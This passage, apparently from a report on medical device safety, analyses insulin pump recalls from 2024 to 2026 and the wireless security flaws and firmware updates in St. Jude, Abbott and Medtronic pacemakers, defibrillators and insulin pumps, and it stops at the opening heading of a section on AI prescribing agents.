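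Under the *Riegel* and *Lohr* rulings, patients injured by a combination of class II parts may find it easier to sue than patients injured by a device with premarket approval, such as the 670G. But a court could block claims over class II parts if it decides that the special controls are sufficiently specific federal requirements. Patients injured by a combination would also have to prove which of up to three companies was at fault.

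## Insulin pump recalls from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, manufacturers recalled insulin systems for faults in the sensor, the controller and the pump, and in the phones, batteries and speakers that work with them. The controller was at fault in only a few recalls. More often, insulin leaked, a pump shut down or an alarm made no sound. In two recalls, pumps stopped treatment because they falsely detected a fault.

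The table groups ten of the recalls by the part that failed. Most of the figures come from FDA notices and records. The number of sensors comes from HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, and the number of receivers comes from MedTech Dive, a trade news site. The figure of 7 million pods comes from Top Class Actions (2026), a site about consumer lawsuits and a weaker source than the others.

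| Part | Fault and start of recall | Devices | Reported injuries | Deaths | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Control-IQ+ misread glucose trends (February 2025) | 148 pumps | Not stated | Not stated | Turn automation off |
| Controller | Control-IQ+ gave unexpected correction doses with one sensor (August 2025) | 122,958 pumps | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently new instructions |
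| Sensor | FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus read too low (November 2025) | About 3 million sensors | 860 | 7 | Discard and replace |
| Phone and power | App drained pump batteries (March 2024) | 85,863 | 224 | None | Two app updates |
| Alarm | Speakers failed in Dexcom receivers (May 2025) | More than 636,000 | At least 56 | None | Replace |
| Alarm | Speaker fault stopped t:slim X2 pumps (July 2025) | Not stated | 59 | None | Software update; replace pumps that fail |
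| Delivery | Tear inside Omnipod 5 pods (March 2026) | At least 1,240,115 pods | 476 | None | Discard and replace |
| Delivery | Tear between Omnipod pods and the skin (May 2026) | About 7 million pods | 24 | None | Discard and replace |
| Fault detection | Mobi pumps detected a false motor fault (October 2025) | 17,745 pumps | 4 | None | Software update |
| Fault detection | Mobi pumps detected false blockages (November 2026) | Not stated | 1,248 | None | Replace some pumps; new instructions for the rest |

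### Two controller defects

Tandem Diabetes Care sold version 7.9 of its pump software with Control-IQ+, an update to its Control-IQ controller. When the sensor temporarily loses its connection, the software estimates glucose levels during the gap from the readings before and after it. If either reading was above 255 mg/dL, version 7.9 calculated the wrong trend and could give too much or too little insulin.

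The trend matters because insulin acts slowly. Suppose glucose was 280 mg/dL before a half-hour gap and 220 after it. It is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, so the person needs less insulin than someone whose glucose is steady at 220. A controller that treated the fall as a rise would deliver more insulin when it should be delivering less.

The defect affected few people. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 of Tandem's small Mobi pumps, and its *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 63 t:slim X2 pumps. Tandem phoned each customer on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately. The pumps could still deliver insulin at the rates users had programmed. This was close to an ideal override because it disabled the faulty part without interrupting treatment, although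 users lost the benefit of automation until Tandem corrected the software.

The second defect affected many more pumps. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of an FDA record, describes pumps with Control-IQ+ that could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. That dose could push glucose too low. The 670G could not have failed this way, because it had no authority to give correction doses. The record names only the G7, so the fault seems to have come from one combination of parts. The FDA had tried to control this risk by requiring the controller's maker to test each combination. The recall also covered older editions of the user guides, which suggests that new instructions were at least part of the remedy.

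The FDA classified the recall of 148 pumps as Class I and the recall of nearly 123,000 as Class II, because the class depends on the danger to each user, not the number of devices.

### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025 Abbott recalled about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave falsely low glucose readings. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, people who trusted such readings for a long time might eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026.

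A closed-loop controller would make a similar mistake. If a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL and the sensor reports 110, a controller with a target of 120 reduces background insulin. Glucose then rises further, and if the sensor keeps reporting half the true value, the controller does little to correct it.

The seven deaths are not evidence about automated insulin delivery. Many people use these sensors without a connected pump and decide their own doses, and the FDA's explanation of the harm concerns decisions people make. Its figures do not show how many of the injured had a sensor connected to a pump. HealthDay reported that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States.

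Abbott had recalled some Libre 3 sensors in 2024 for the opposite error, falsely high readings, which are more dangerous in the short term because they can cause an insulin overdose. But the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* reports only two injuries and no deaths for that recall, which involved what the agency called a small number of sensors. A less dangerous error can injure more people if it affects more sensors or takes longer to discover.

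In 2025, Abbott told patients to check their sensors' serial numbers, throw away affected sensors and request free replacements. It also advised them to use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match how they felt. Newer systems do not require the daily fingersticks that the 670G did, so their users have lost a routine check that could reveal that a sensor was reading far too low.

### A phone app and two kinds of speaker

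Users of the t:slim X2 insulin pump could view its data and control some of its functions with an iPhone app. In version 2.7, released in February 2024, the app could crash repeatedly. The phone's operating system automatically restarted it each time, and each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, this drained the pump's battery, and the pump could shut down earlier than the user expected. A shutdown would stop insulin delivery even if the app had sent no wrong commands.

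Tandem released a corrected version and advised users to charge the pump before going to sleep. In August it told them that batteries might still be draining after the update, and 11 days later it released another version. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) also lists the company's earlier recalls, including one from 2025 in Israel, where the app had pairing and display problems on phones set to a right-to-left language.

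Dexcom recalled handheld receivers that show readings from its sensors. Defective foam or an assembly error could let the speaker lose contact with the circuit board, according to MedTech Dive. The receiver might then make no sound when glucose was dangerously low or high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* warned that a speaker that passed a test could still fail later. A silent receiver does not change the dose, but many fallbacks depend on its warning.

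The speaker in the t:slim X2 caused a different problem. AdaptHealth's *Urgent medical device Correction Tandem Malfunction 16 speaker t slim X2* (2025) explains that the pump measures the electric current flowing through its speaker and declares a malfunction if the current is outside the expected range. Some speakers had faulty wiring, so the pump detected a real fault, but it then permanently stopped insulin delivery and cut off communication with the glucose sensor.

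The pump therefore stopped delivering insulin when its speaker was least able to sound an alarm. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the t:slim X2, Tandem advised users to turn on notifications in its phone app, and Dexcom users to run Dexcom's app as a second source of alarms. It also promised a software update that would detect speaker problems earlier and make the pump vibrate persistently. Tandem did not say that the updated pump would keep delivering insulin after the speaker failed.

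### Insulin that never reached the body

Insulet's Omnipod is a disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin and usually lasts three days. In March 2026 Insulet recalled Omnipod 5 pods in which manufacturing had damaged the soft tube that carries insulin into the body, so insulin could leak inside the pod. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) lists 1,240,115 pods for one model.

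The Omnipod 5 had no reliable way to detect the leak. If enough insulin reached the electronics to cause a short circuit, the pod sounded an alarm and stopped. Otherwise, the user might see an alert only after glucose had stayed high and the controller had reached the maximum it could deliver automatically. The FDA points out that this alert does not detect the leak.

With a small leak, feedback could delay the alert further. If half the insulin escapes and the person needs 1 unit an hour, the controller can keep glucose near its target by ordering 2. The screen shows normal glucose, and only the unusually high insulin delivery suggests a problem. If the leak grows or the person eats a large meal, the controller may reach its limit and glucose will rise. The pump's logs would not confirm a leak, since they would show that the pod pumped out everything the controller ordered.

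Insulet expanded the recall in April and told users they might not be able to detect the defect. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warned them not to rely only on alarms and said the risk increased if they used several affected pods in a row.

In May Insulet recalled more pods because of a tear in the tubing between the pod and the skin. The recall included the Omnipod 5, the Omnipod DASH and the original Omnipod. Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, according to a second FDA notice, also titled *Insulin Pump Recall*, but the leak could go unnoticed. A tubing defect like this could affect a patient whether or not a controller was choosing the doses.

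### Pumps that stopped for faults that did not exist

Tandem's Mobi alerts its user with sounds and a small vibration motor. The software checks the current through this motor, as it does with the t:slim X2's speaker. Some versions of the software could wrongly detect a fault in a working motor. When this happened, the pump stopped delivering insulin, cut off the glucose readings and lost contact with the phone app, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi. The vibration motor plays no part in delivering insulin, which a separate mechanism pushes out of the cartridge.

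Tandem's recall affected 17,745 pumps, according to RecallCheck's copy of the FDA entry. Tandem wrote to customers on 6 October 2025 and offered a software update downloadable through the app. The FDA classified the recall a month later but did not publish its notice until 2026, MedTech Dive reported. By early November 2025, Tandem had reported four serious injuries.

The other false alarm did far more reported harm. Insulin pumps check for blockages because a kinked or clogged tube can cut off the supply. Some Mobi pumps raised blockage alarms when insulin was flowing normally, and suspended delivery. Delivery stayed suspended until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement. As of 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

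Tandem's recall removed certain Mobi pumps from use, and the company sent new instructions to people with other Mobi pumps. According to *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026), users had to check their serial numbers to find out whether they needed a replacement.

### Why stopping can be the dangerous choice

Stopping a machine that may be faulty is the right response for some treatments. When SEDASYS stopped propofol, the drug wore off within minutes and the patient woke up. Stopping an insulin pump is riskier because people with type 1 diabetes cannot stay well without insulin, and pump users have very little in reserve. Pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, whereas people who inject long-acting insulin have a supply under the skin that lasts for many hours.

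A simple model gives an idea of the timing. Suppose half the insulin acting in the body wears off every hour and a half. The share remaining t hours after the pump stops is

(1/2)^(t/1.5)

About 40 per cent of the insulin remains after two hours, the longest suspension the 530G allowed if nobody responded. After four hours 16 per cent remains, and less than 3 per cent remains after eight hours, the length of a night's sleep. Real absorption varies between people and with the size of the last dose, but the model shows why a time limit matters. The Mobi's suspension for a suspected blockage had no such limit and lasted until somebody responded.

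If the tube is blocked, stopping the pump does the patient little harm, because the insulin is not arriving anyway. It also keeps pressure from building up behind the blockage and releasing a larger dose when the tube clears. If the tube is open, a false alarm alone would only be annoying, but stopping the pump cuts off the insulin and causes the problem the alarm is meant to warn about.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false stops if it checks often enough. Suppose a pump checks for a blockage every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and stops by mistake once in every 10,000 checks. Its user would have a false stop about every 35 days. A less sensitive detector would cause fewer false stops but take longer to find real blockages. Doctors faced the same trade-off when they programmed defibrillators to wait longer before treating, although a pump's false stop withholds treatment.

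Repeated false alarms can lead users to dismiss real ones. Someone whose pump has reported six blockages that weren't there may reasonably assume the seventh is false too, press the button to resume, and go back to sleep with a blocked tube.

For many faults, the pump could do something less drastic. A pump with a broken speaker could keep delivering background insulin, as the 670G did in Safe Basal, and alert the user by vibrating and sending messages to their phone. The designers probably worried that a pump that could not sound an alarm might later fail unnoticed. That risk is real, but stopping the pump cuts off insulin immediately to prevent an interruption that might never happen.

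Some faults do justify an immediate stop. If the pump may be delivering too much insulin, a few hours without any is usually safer. A single rule for every malfunction is therefore a poor design, because the right response depends on whether the fault is more likely to cause too much insulin or too little, how quickly each would do harm, and whether anyone is awake to take over.

### What the injury counts can and cannot show

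The counts help show how devices fail. For example, if reports continue after an update, the update may not have worked. A count can also show that a hazard is more than theoretical. The 1,248 reported serious injuries make it unreasonable to dismiss false blockage alarms as a nuisance.

Injury counts are much less useful for ranking devices, partly because they change so quickly. When Tandem began notifying users about its iPhone app on 26 March 2024, it knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. Less than three weeks later the count was 224. The first Omnipod recall started with 18 serious cases, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks*, and five weeks later there were 476. Some of the later reports may describe new injuries, but others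 probably came from people who learned from the recall what had caused an earlier emergency.

This makes the two Omnipod recalls hard to compare. Insulet counted the 24 injuries in the second recall six days before it wrote to customers. At a similar stage, the first recall had 18, and its count later reached 476. Abbott's count of serious injuries grew more slowly, from 736 in mid-November 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, to 860 in early January.

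Injury counts also depend on how an injury is defined. For the faulty t:slim X2 speakers, Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) announced 59 injuries and 700 "confirmed adverse events", which it defined as confirmed high blood sugar, an event requiring medical intervention, or both. A journalist could honestly report either number, though the second is nearly 12 times the first. The FDA's notices refer sometimes to "reported injuries" and sometimes to "serious injuries", so the table's injury column mixes categories.

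Estimating risk from an injury count requires knowing how many people used the device and for how long, not just how many devices were recalled. The two faults had similar injury rates per recalled device, at about one per 2,600 pods (476 injuries among 1,240,115 pods) and one per 4,400 Mobi pumps (four among 17,745). But a person uses about 122 pods a year, so someone who wore only affected pods would have a yearly injury risk of nearly 5 per cent. If the Mobi pumps ran the faulty software for an average of a year, the yearly risk from the false motor fault was about 0.02 per cent, some 200 times lower.

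Both estimates are rough. Many recalled pods were never worn, so the true risk per pod worn would be higher, and some of the 476 injuries may have involved pods outside the 1.24 million. Unreported injuries would raise both estimates. For the false blockage alarms, the FDA's announcement includes a count but not the number of users, so even a rough estimate is impossible.

Some kinds of failure may also go unreported more often than others. A pump that stops and displays a malfunction code gives its user an obvious explanation for high glucose. If a controller delivers one unit of insulin too many after dinner, the user may blame the meal, exercise or their own carbohydrate estimate. The FDA's records for the two Control-IQ+ recalls give no injury counts, so they are not evidence that controllers rarely hurt anyone. Makers can also handle complaints badly. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA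 sent a warning letter in 2026 to Beta Bionics, the iLet's maker, over its handling of complaints about severe low and high glucose.

Even a perfect count of the emergencies caused by pump faults would not show whether automated treatment was safer than manual treatment. People with type 1 diabetes have emergencies however they take their insulin. Suppose that 40,000 people would have 1,200 emergencies a year with manual treatment, and that an automated pump prevents 600 of them but causes 300 new ones through its faults. Its users would have 900 emergencies, a quarter fewer. The manufacturer would report the 300 emergencies the pump caused but not the 600 it prevented. If the pump prevented only 200, its users would have 1,300 emergencies, more than with manual treatment, and the manufacturer would still report 300.

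Randomised trials, such as those of Control-IQ and the OpenAPS algorithm, provide the missing comparison, but they are too small to measure rare emergencies or find most manufacturing defects. Manufacturers could partly make up for this by publishing failures per day of use. Many should be able to estimate this rate, because pumps record their alarms and doses and many users upload the data. The number of false blockage alarms per 1,000 days of use, with the number of hours that insulin was off, would be much more informative about the Mobi than the total of 1,248.

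## Wireless reprogramming of pacemakers and insulin pumps

The insulin pump recalls of 2024 to 2026 were for accidental faults. Somebody could also interfere with a device deliberately, because many insulin pumps and heart implants accept commands by radio. Security researchers have shown this to be possible for several models, and manufacturers have had to change or withdraw devices as a result. There is no known case of such an attack harming a patient.

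### Why the devices have radios

A pacemaker is an implant that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. Doctors use a wireless programmer in the clinic to change the settings of a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator without surgery. Many implants also send their records by radio to a transmitter in the patient's home, which forwards them to the clinic over a phone line or the internet. Medtronic (2019) says this monitoring detects arrhythmias earlier, reduces hospital visits and improves survival.

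Insulin pumps use radio to receive readings from glucose meters and sensors, and some also accept commands from a remote control. Automated pumps like the 670G need this radio link.

Changing a device's settings is more dangerous than reading its data. A doctor interviewed for the study *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* said that pacemakers could send data to a server but that doctors could not reprogram them remotely, largely because companies worried about security. The study also describes the best-known early demonstration of the danger, in which American researchers in 2008 used readily available radio equipment and software to alter a defibrillator's settings and stored information.

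### Letting doctors in and keeping strangers out

Suppose a patient with an implanted defibrillator collapses in a city far from home. Emergency staff may need to read the device and change its settings within minutes, but the patient is unconscious and cannot give them a password. Requiring a secret such as a password would keep the staff from using the device, while accepting commands from anyone with a suitable radio would also allow a stranger to reprogram it.

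One solution is a single code that opens every device of a given type. Any hospital with the manufacturer's equipment can then access the device, but one leak exposes every patient. St. Jude Medical, a large maker of heart implants, built a universal unlock code into its defibrillators for emergencies. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), the company recorded this code as a safety measure but never assessed it as a hazard, even though outside assessors it had hired called it exploitable in 2014. The FDA had already advised manufacturers in June 2013 to avoid hard-coded passwords (Menon, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, 2026). In its letter, the agency objected to St. Jude's failure to consider the code's risk, not to emergency access itself.

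A separate code for each patient would limit the damage from a leak to one person. But it would work in an emergency only if staff anywhere could obtain the right code at any hour.

Physical closeness is another way to tell a doctor from a stranger. A magnet on the chest suspends a defibrillator's shocks without any password, and a clinician installing new software on an Abbott implant has to hold a wand over it throughout. Both are easy for an emergency doctor but impossible from across the room. Longer-range radio weakens this protection but allows conveniences such as monitoring a patient who is asleep.

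Manufacturers can also make the implant accept commands only from authorised equipment. An emergency department with the manufacturer's programmer can then treat a patient it has never seen. But the programmer needs protecting too. In October 2018 the FDA warned that some Medtronic programmers did not verify their network connection before downloading software, which could let an outsider tamper with the programmers. Medtronic then blocked those programmers from its update network.

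A patient can avoid the problem by giving up the wireless link. Dick Cheney, a former US vice president, said in a 2013 television interview that he'd had the wireless function of his heart implant turned off to reduce the chance of tampering. Most patients would be worse off doing this, because they would also lose remote monitoring.

### The short seller's report on St. Jude

In April 2016 St. Jude agreed to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion. On 25 August, the security firm MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging that attackers could interfere with St. Jude's implants through its home transmitter, Merlin@home. Muddy Waters had bet against St. Jude by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. MedSec had agreed to share the profits. Pressman (2016) reported in *Hacking Report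 on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* that the shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day.

Security researchers normally tell a manufacturer about a flaw before they tell the public, so that it can prepare a fix. MedSec did not, so patients learned of a possible danger when nobody could yet do anything about it. The two firms also had a financial reason to make the danger sound as bad as possible. However, a private warning might have achieved little, since St. Jude's own assessors had warned it two years earlier and it had not dealt with the warning properly.

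Researchers at the University of Michigan soon challenged part of the report's evidence, a set of error messages presented as proof of a successful attack on a defibrillator. The Michigan team got the same messages from a new, working defibrillator whose leads were not connected to a heart. According to the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), Kevin Fu, who led the work, called the report inconclusive but said the team was not calling it false. He added that patients were far safer with their devices than without them.

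St. Jude sued both firms on 7 September, accusing them of spreading false information to lower its share price, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016). In October the defendants filed a 53-page report from another security company, Bishop Fox, which had checked the claims with help from outside specialists and found them "by and large, accurate". The FDA, which was still investigating, told patients to keep using their devices because the benefits far outweighed any security risk, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

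On 9 January 2017, days after Abbott had completed the purchase (Fortune, 2017), the FDA confirmed that an unauthorised person could alter a home transmitter and use it to change an implant's programming, which could drain the battery or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks. *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2017) reproduces the notice, in which the FDA also said it had received no reports of harm. St. Jude sent a software fix automatically to every transmitter that was plugged in and connected. MedSec was therefore right that the products had a serious vulnerability, although the error messages did not prove it, as the Michigan team had said.

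FDA inspectors visited the company's plant in California that February. Their findings, in the April warning letter, suggest that the company's own practices contributed to the vulnerability. The assessors hired in 2014 had reported that several risks were not adequately controlled, but the company had rated the remaining risk as acceptable. It had tested whether the transmitter opened its network ports for authorised connections, but not whether it kept them closed to unauthorised ones. It had also released the January fix without confirming that it had finished checking that the fix worked and did not harm the rest of the device.

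The letter also criticised the company's handling of an accidental defect, in which lithium deposits could short-circuit a defibrillator's battery and drain it early. The company knew of a death related to this defect in 2014 but left it out of presentations to its managers and medical advisers. The security flaws that caused the fall in the share price had no known victims.

### Updating 465,000 pacemakers

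The January fix changed only the transmitters. Protecting the implants required new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware. The FDA approved a firmware update for the company's pacemakers on 23 August 2017. The update was legally a recall, and the FDA announced it six days later in a notice that appears in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017).

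The FDA confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could change a pacemaker's programming. That person would have to be highly skilled and near the patient, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. With the new firmware, a pacemaker accepts communication only from equipment that provides authorisation, such as Abbott's programmers and home transmitters.

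Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing at a steady 67 beats a minute, and then returned to its previous settings. Clinicians were to print or save those settings first in case the update erased them.

The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution. At the death rate in the Canadian survey of recalled defibrillators, replacing all 465,000 pacemakers would kill about 1,700 people. Even the lowest plausible rate from that survey would mean more than 200 deaths.

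Updating the firmware was much safer than surgery, but it could still go wrong. The FDA published failure rates from the company's earlier firmware updates, and the last column of the table below shows how many failures those rates would produce across all 465,000 pacemakers.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
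| Loss of the programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

That makes about 870 malfunctions if no pacemaker has more than one. Most would be minor, because a clinician could repeat the update or re-enter the settings, but the 14 complete failures would be serious. For patients whose hearts depend on pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the pacemaker.

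Against these 14 failures, there were no known attacks. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, said the company had received no reports of anyone compromising one of the pacemakers. Suppose a is the chance that an attacker will disable a given pacemaker during the rest of its life, and that the update removes this risk completely. Updating everyone then reduces the number of disabled pacemakers only if

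a > 0.003%

or, in other words, if attackers would otherwise disable more than 14 of the 465,000.

The 3/n rule, applied earlier to the insulin trials, is unreliable for attacks because it assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out parts, but an attacker chooses whom to target and when, and a method that works on one pacemaker will probably work on others of the same model. With no attacks on 465,000 pacemakers, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.0006 per cent, which is well below the threshold and would count against updating. But years without an attack are weak evidence of what would happen if somebody published an easy method.

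A failed update is also less dangerous than an attack, because it happens in front of a clinician, while an attack could happen anywhere. This is another reason to update, particularly for someone who does not depend on pacing and will have the device for many years. A patient who depends on pacing and whose device is due for replacement soon would benefit less from the update and be at greater risk if it failed. The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients, which was sensible given how much these circumstances vary.

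Later figures show that the published rates were about right for the worst outcome but too low for minor ones. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) reports that 0.62 per cent of updates were incomplete and left the pacemaker in backup mode, nearly four times the predicted rate. The manufacturer's technical staff helped resolve every case. By 2020, nine of 220,500 updated pacemakers worldwide had to be replaced because of the update. At that rate, updating all 465,000 would mean replacing about 19.

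### Defibrillators, and the patients who did not update

*Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018) reports that Abbott extended the firmware update to 11 families of defibrillators in April 2018. Sophos put the number of affected patients at about 350,000. This update also made the defibrillator vibrate if its battery was draining too fast, so patients would benefit even without an attack. The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients, a firmer position than the agency had taken on the pacemaker update. Clinicians could switch off the radio in older defibrillators that could not accept the new firmware.

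A defibrillator cannot deliver shocks during the three-minute update. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) explains that the programmer blocks the update if the patient's ventricles are beating fast, because the patient may soon need a shock.

By September 2019, doctors had updated about 406,000 Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide, roughly a quarter of those in use. Abbott counted complications of any kind in 0.032 per cent of updates, or about 130 patients, most of whom felt discomfort from the backup pacing. Uptake varied widely between clinics. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* describes one study in which a quarter of 10,854 pacemaker patients had the update and a Canadian study in which only 3.9 per cent of 155 did. Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were more likely to get the update. Doctors found it hard to advise patients when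 the update had a small known risk and the attack was hypothetical.

By contrast, the January 2017 fix installed itself, so it reached nearly all the home transmitters in active use. Automatic updates close a vulnerability quickly, but patients can't decline them, and a faulty fix could spread to everyone at once. Abbott's mixed approach left many patients with a new transmitter program and old firmware in the implant.

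This combination probably led to the shocks that a 56-year-old woman in Virginia received while sitting on her couch. Qian, Channels and colleagues report in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* that her defibrillator had lost and regained contact with its home transmitter several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode. Her doctors had set it to treat rhythms above 160 beats a minute, but in backup mode it treated anything above 146, after only 12 fast beats. She received two painful shocks about two hours apart.

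Atrial fibrillation, which she had had a month earlier, most likely triggered the shocks, but nobody could be sure because the defibrillator did not store heart recordings in backup mode. A defence against attacks had injured the patient, although no attacker was involved. The backup settings were also much quicker to treat than those experts have recommended since MADIT-RIT for patients without a previous arrhythmia. The designers probably accepted more inappropriate shocks so that the fallback would not miss a lethal rhythm in any patient.

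When the new firmware detects a possible attack, it turns off the radio until the patient visits a clinic. This is a better fallback because it blocks outside commands without resetting the treatment, although the patient loses remote monitoring in the meantime.

Qian and colleagues cite company data in which roughly 250 of about 83,000 monitored defibrillators (0.30 per cent) had reset themselves in this way. All the devices that reset had the old firmware, so the rate among defibrillators without the update must have been higher. Of 196,800 updated defibrillators, eight (0.004 per cent) had to be replaced because of the update. A reset is less serious than a replacement, since a clinician can reverse it and it does not always lead to a shock. Still, these figures favour updating a defibrillator even if nobody ever attacks it. A 2020 analysis had called delaying the update justifiable because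 nobody had reported an attack, but that argument did not account for the resets.

### Medtronic's pumps that could not be updated

In March 2019 the FDA warned that the radio system in many Medtronic defibrillators had no encryption and no way to check who was sending a command. Medtronic said an attacker would typically have to be within six metres, that it was developing updates, and that patients should keep using their devices and monitors. The FDA added that patients should use only home monitors from their healthcare provider.

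Three months later Medtronic faced a similar problem in insulin pumps but could not fix it with software. On 27 June 2019 it recalled the MiniMed 508 and several MiniMed Paradigm models, listed in the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Someone nearby could connect to one of these pumps and make it deliver too much insulin or none. The FDA attributed the problem to the pumps' design. The agency knew of no confirmed harm, according to *FDA issues warning* (2019), a notice from the endocrinologists' society AACE.

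The recall covered 11 pump models and about 4,000 American patients, a figure from the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). RAPS reported that Medtronic offered these patients other pumps and suggested the 670G. While they waited, patients were to keep the pump and its connected devices under their own control, keep the pump's serial number private and check their glucose regularly.

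Replacing these insulin pumps made sense because it requires no surgery. But hobbyists had built automated systems that relied on the old pumps' security weakness, and they could lose those systems by switching to a more secure pump.

### The warnings since 2013 and the evidence on harm

Menon's review covers all 18 cybersecurity warnings that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Five concerned heart implants or the equipment that communicates with them, and two concerned Medtronic insulin pumps, the second of which was issued in September 2022. The only warning from 2025 was about patient monitoring systems.

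The FDA issued 11 of the 18 listed warnings between 2019 and 2022 and only one after that, which does not really support Menon's description of a notable increase over time. Fewer warnings do not necessarily mean safer devices, since the number also depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws and which flaws the FDA considers serious enough to announce.

The FDA reported no injuries or deaths from any of these vulnerabilities, and Qian and colleagues likewise wrote that no known harm had resulted from an attack on a heart implant. This record may be incomplete, because an attack that drained a battery or changed a setting could look like an ordinary malfunction. St. Jude's own analysts repeatedly wrote that the cause of a drained battery "could not be determined" even when they had evidence of the lithium defect, and investigators could miss a deliberate cause just as easily.

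Still, hundreds of thousands of people lived with vulnerable devices for years, and many people had reasons to look for victims. Muddy Waters, for example, stood to gain from finding one. Attacks that harmed patients were therefore probably very rare or nonexistent. This is weaker evidence about future attacks, for the same reason that the 3/n rule was misleading.

### Section 524B

When the FDA criticised St. Jude's security in 2017, it relied on general rules about how manufacturers design and test devices. In December 2022, Congress added a law specific to device cybersecurity, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which are broadly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It covers applications by every main route to market, including 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval, according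 to 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance*.

A manufacturer applying to sell a cyber device must do the following:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for handling those that outsiders report;
- have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and make updates available;
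- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The first requirement gives researchers a better alternative to MedSec's approach, if manufacturers act on what researchers report. The second should make it harder to sell a pump that nobody can update. The bill of materials addresses a problem the FDA warned about in October 2019, when researchers found flaws in IPnet, a networking software component. Many medical devices contained it, and its original supplier no longer supported some of the versions in use. With a list of components, a manufacturer or hospital can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its devices.

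The phrase "related systems" matters for implants because attackers may reach them through a transmitter or programmer. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the FDA's definition of a cyber device "expansive". A narrow definition could have left out implants that connect to the internet only through other equipment.

The FDA explains how to meet these requirements in its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices. According to the Federal Register (2025), the June 2025 version updated the 2023 guidance and added what manufacturers of cyber devices generally need to submit. The FDA (2026) replaced it with the current version in February 2026. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes the changes as minor and says they align the guidance with the FDA's new quality rules. Manufacturers may depart from the guidance but not from section 524B itself. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*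 (2025) also links the requirements to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that obtain federal payments through false statements.

Section 524B would not have solved Abbott's main problem, which was that three-quarters of its implants still lacked the update two years after the programme began. The law requires manufacturers to offer updates, but patients and doctors still decide whether to install them. Its duties also arise when a manufacturer applies to the FDA, so it does not by itself require new security features in devices implanted before it took effect.

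## AI agents that prescribe and adjust treatment

Insulin pumps and implantable defibrillators act on a few measurements and choose from a narrow range of actions, and the FDA reviewed them before they went on sale. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot on different terms. Under a contract with the state, an AI agent from the company Doctronic questions patients online and decides whether to recommend renewing their prescriptions. A federal research agency is paying several teams to build an agent that can change heart-failure treatment and to get FDA authorisation for it.

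### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

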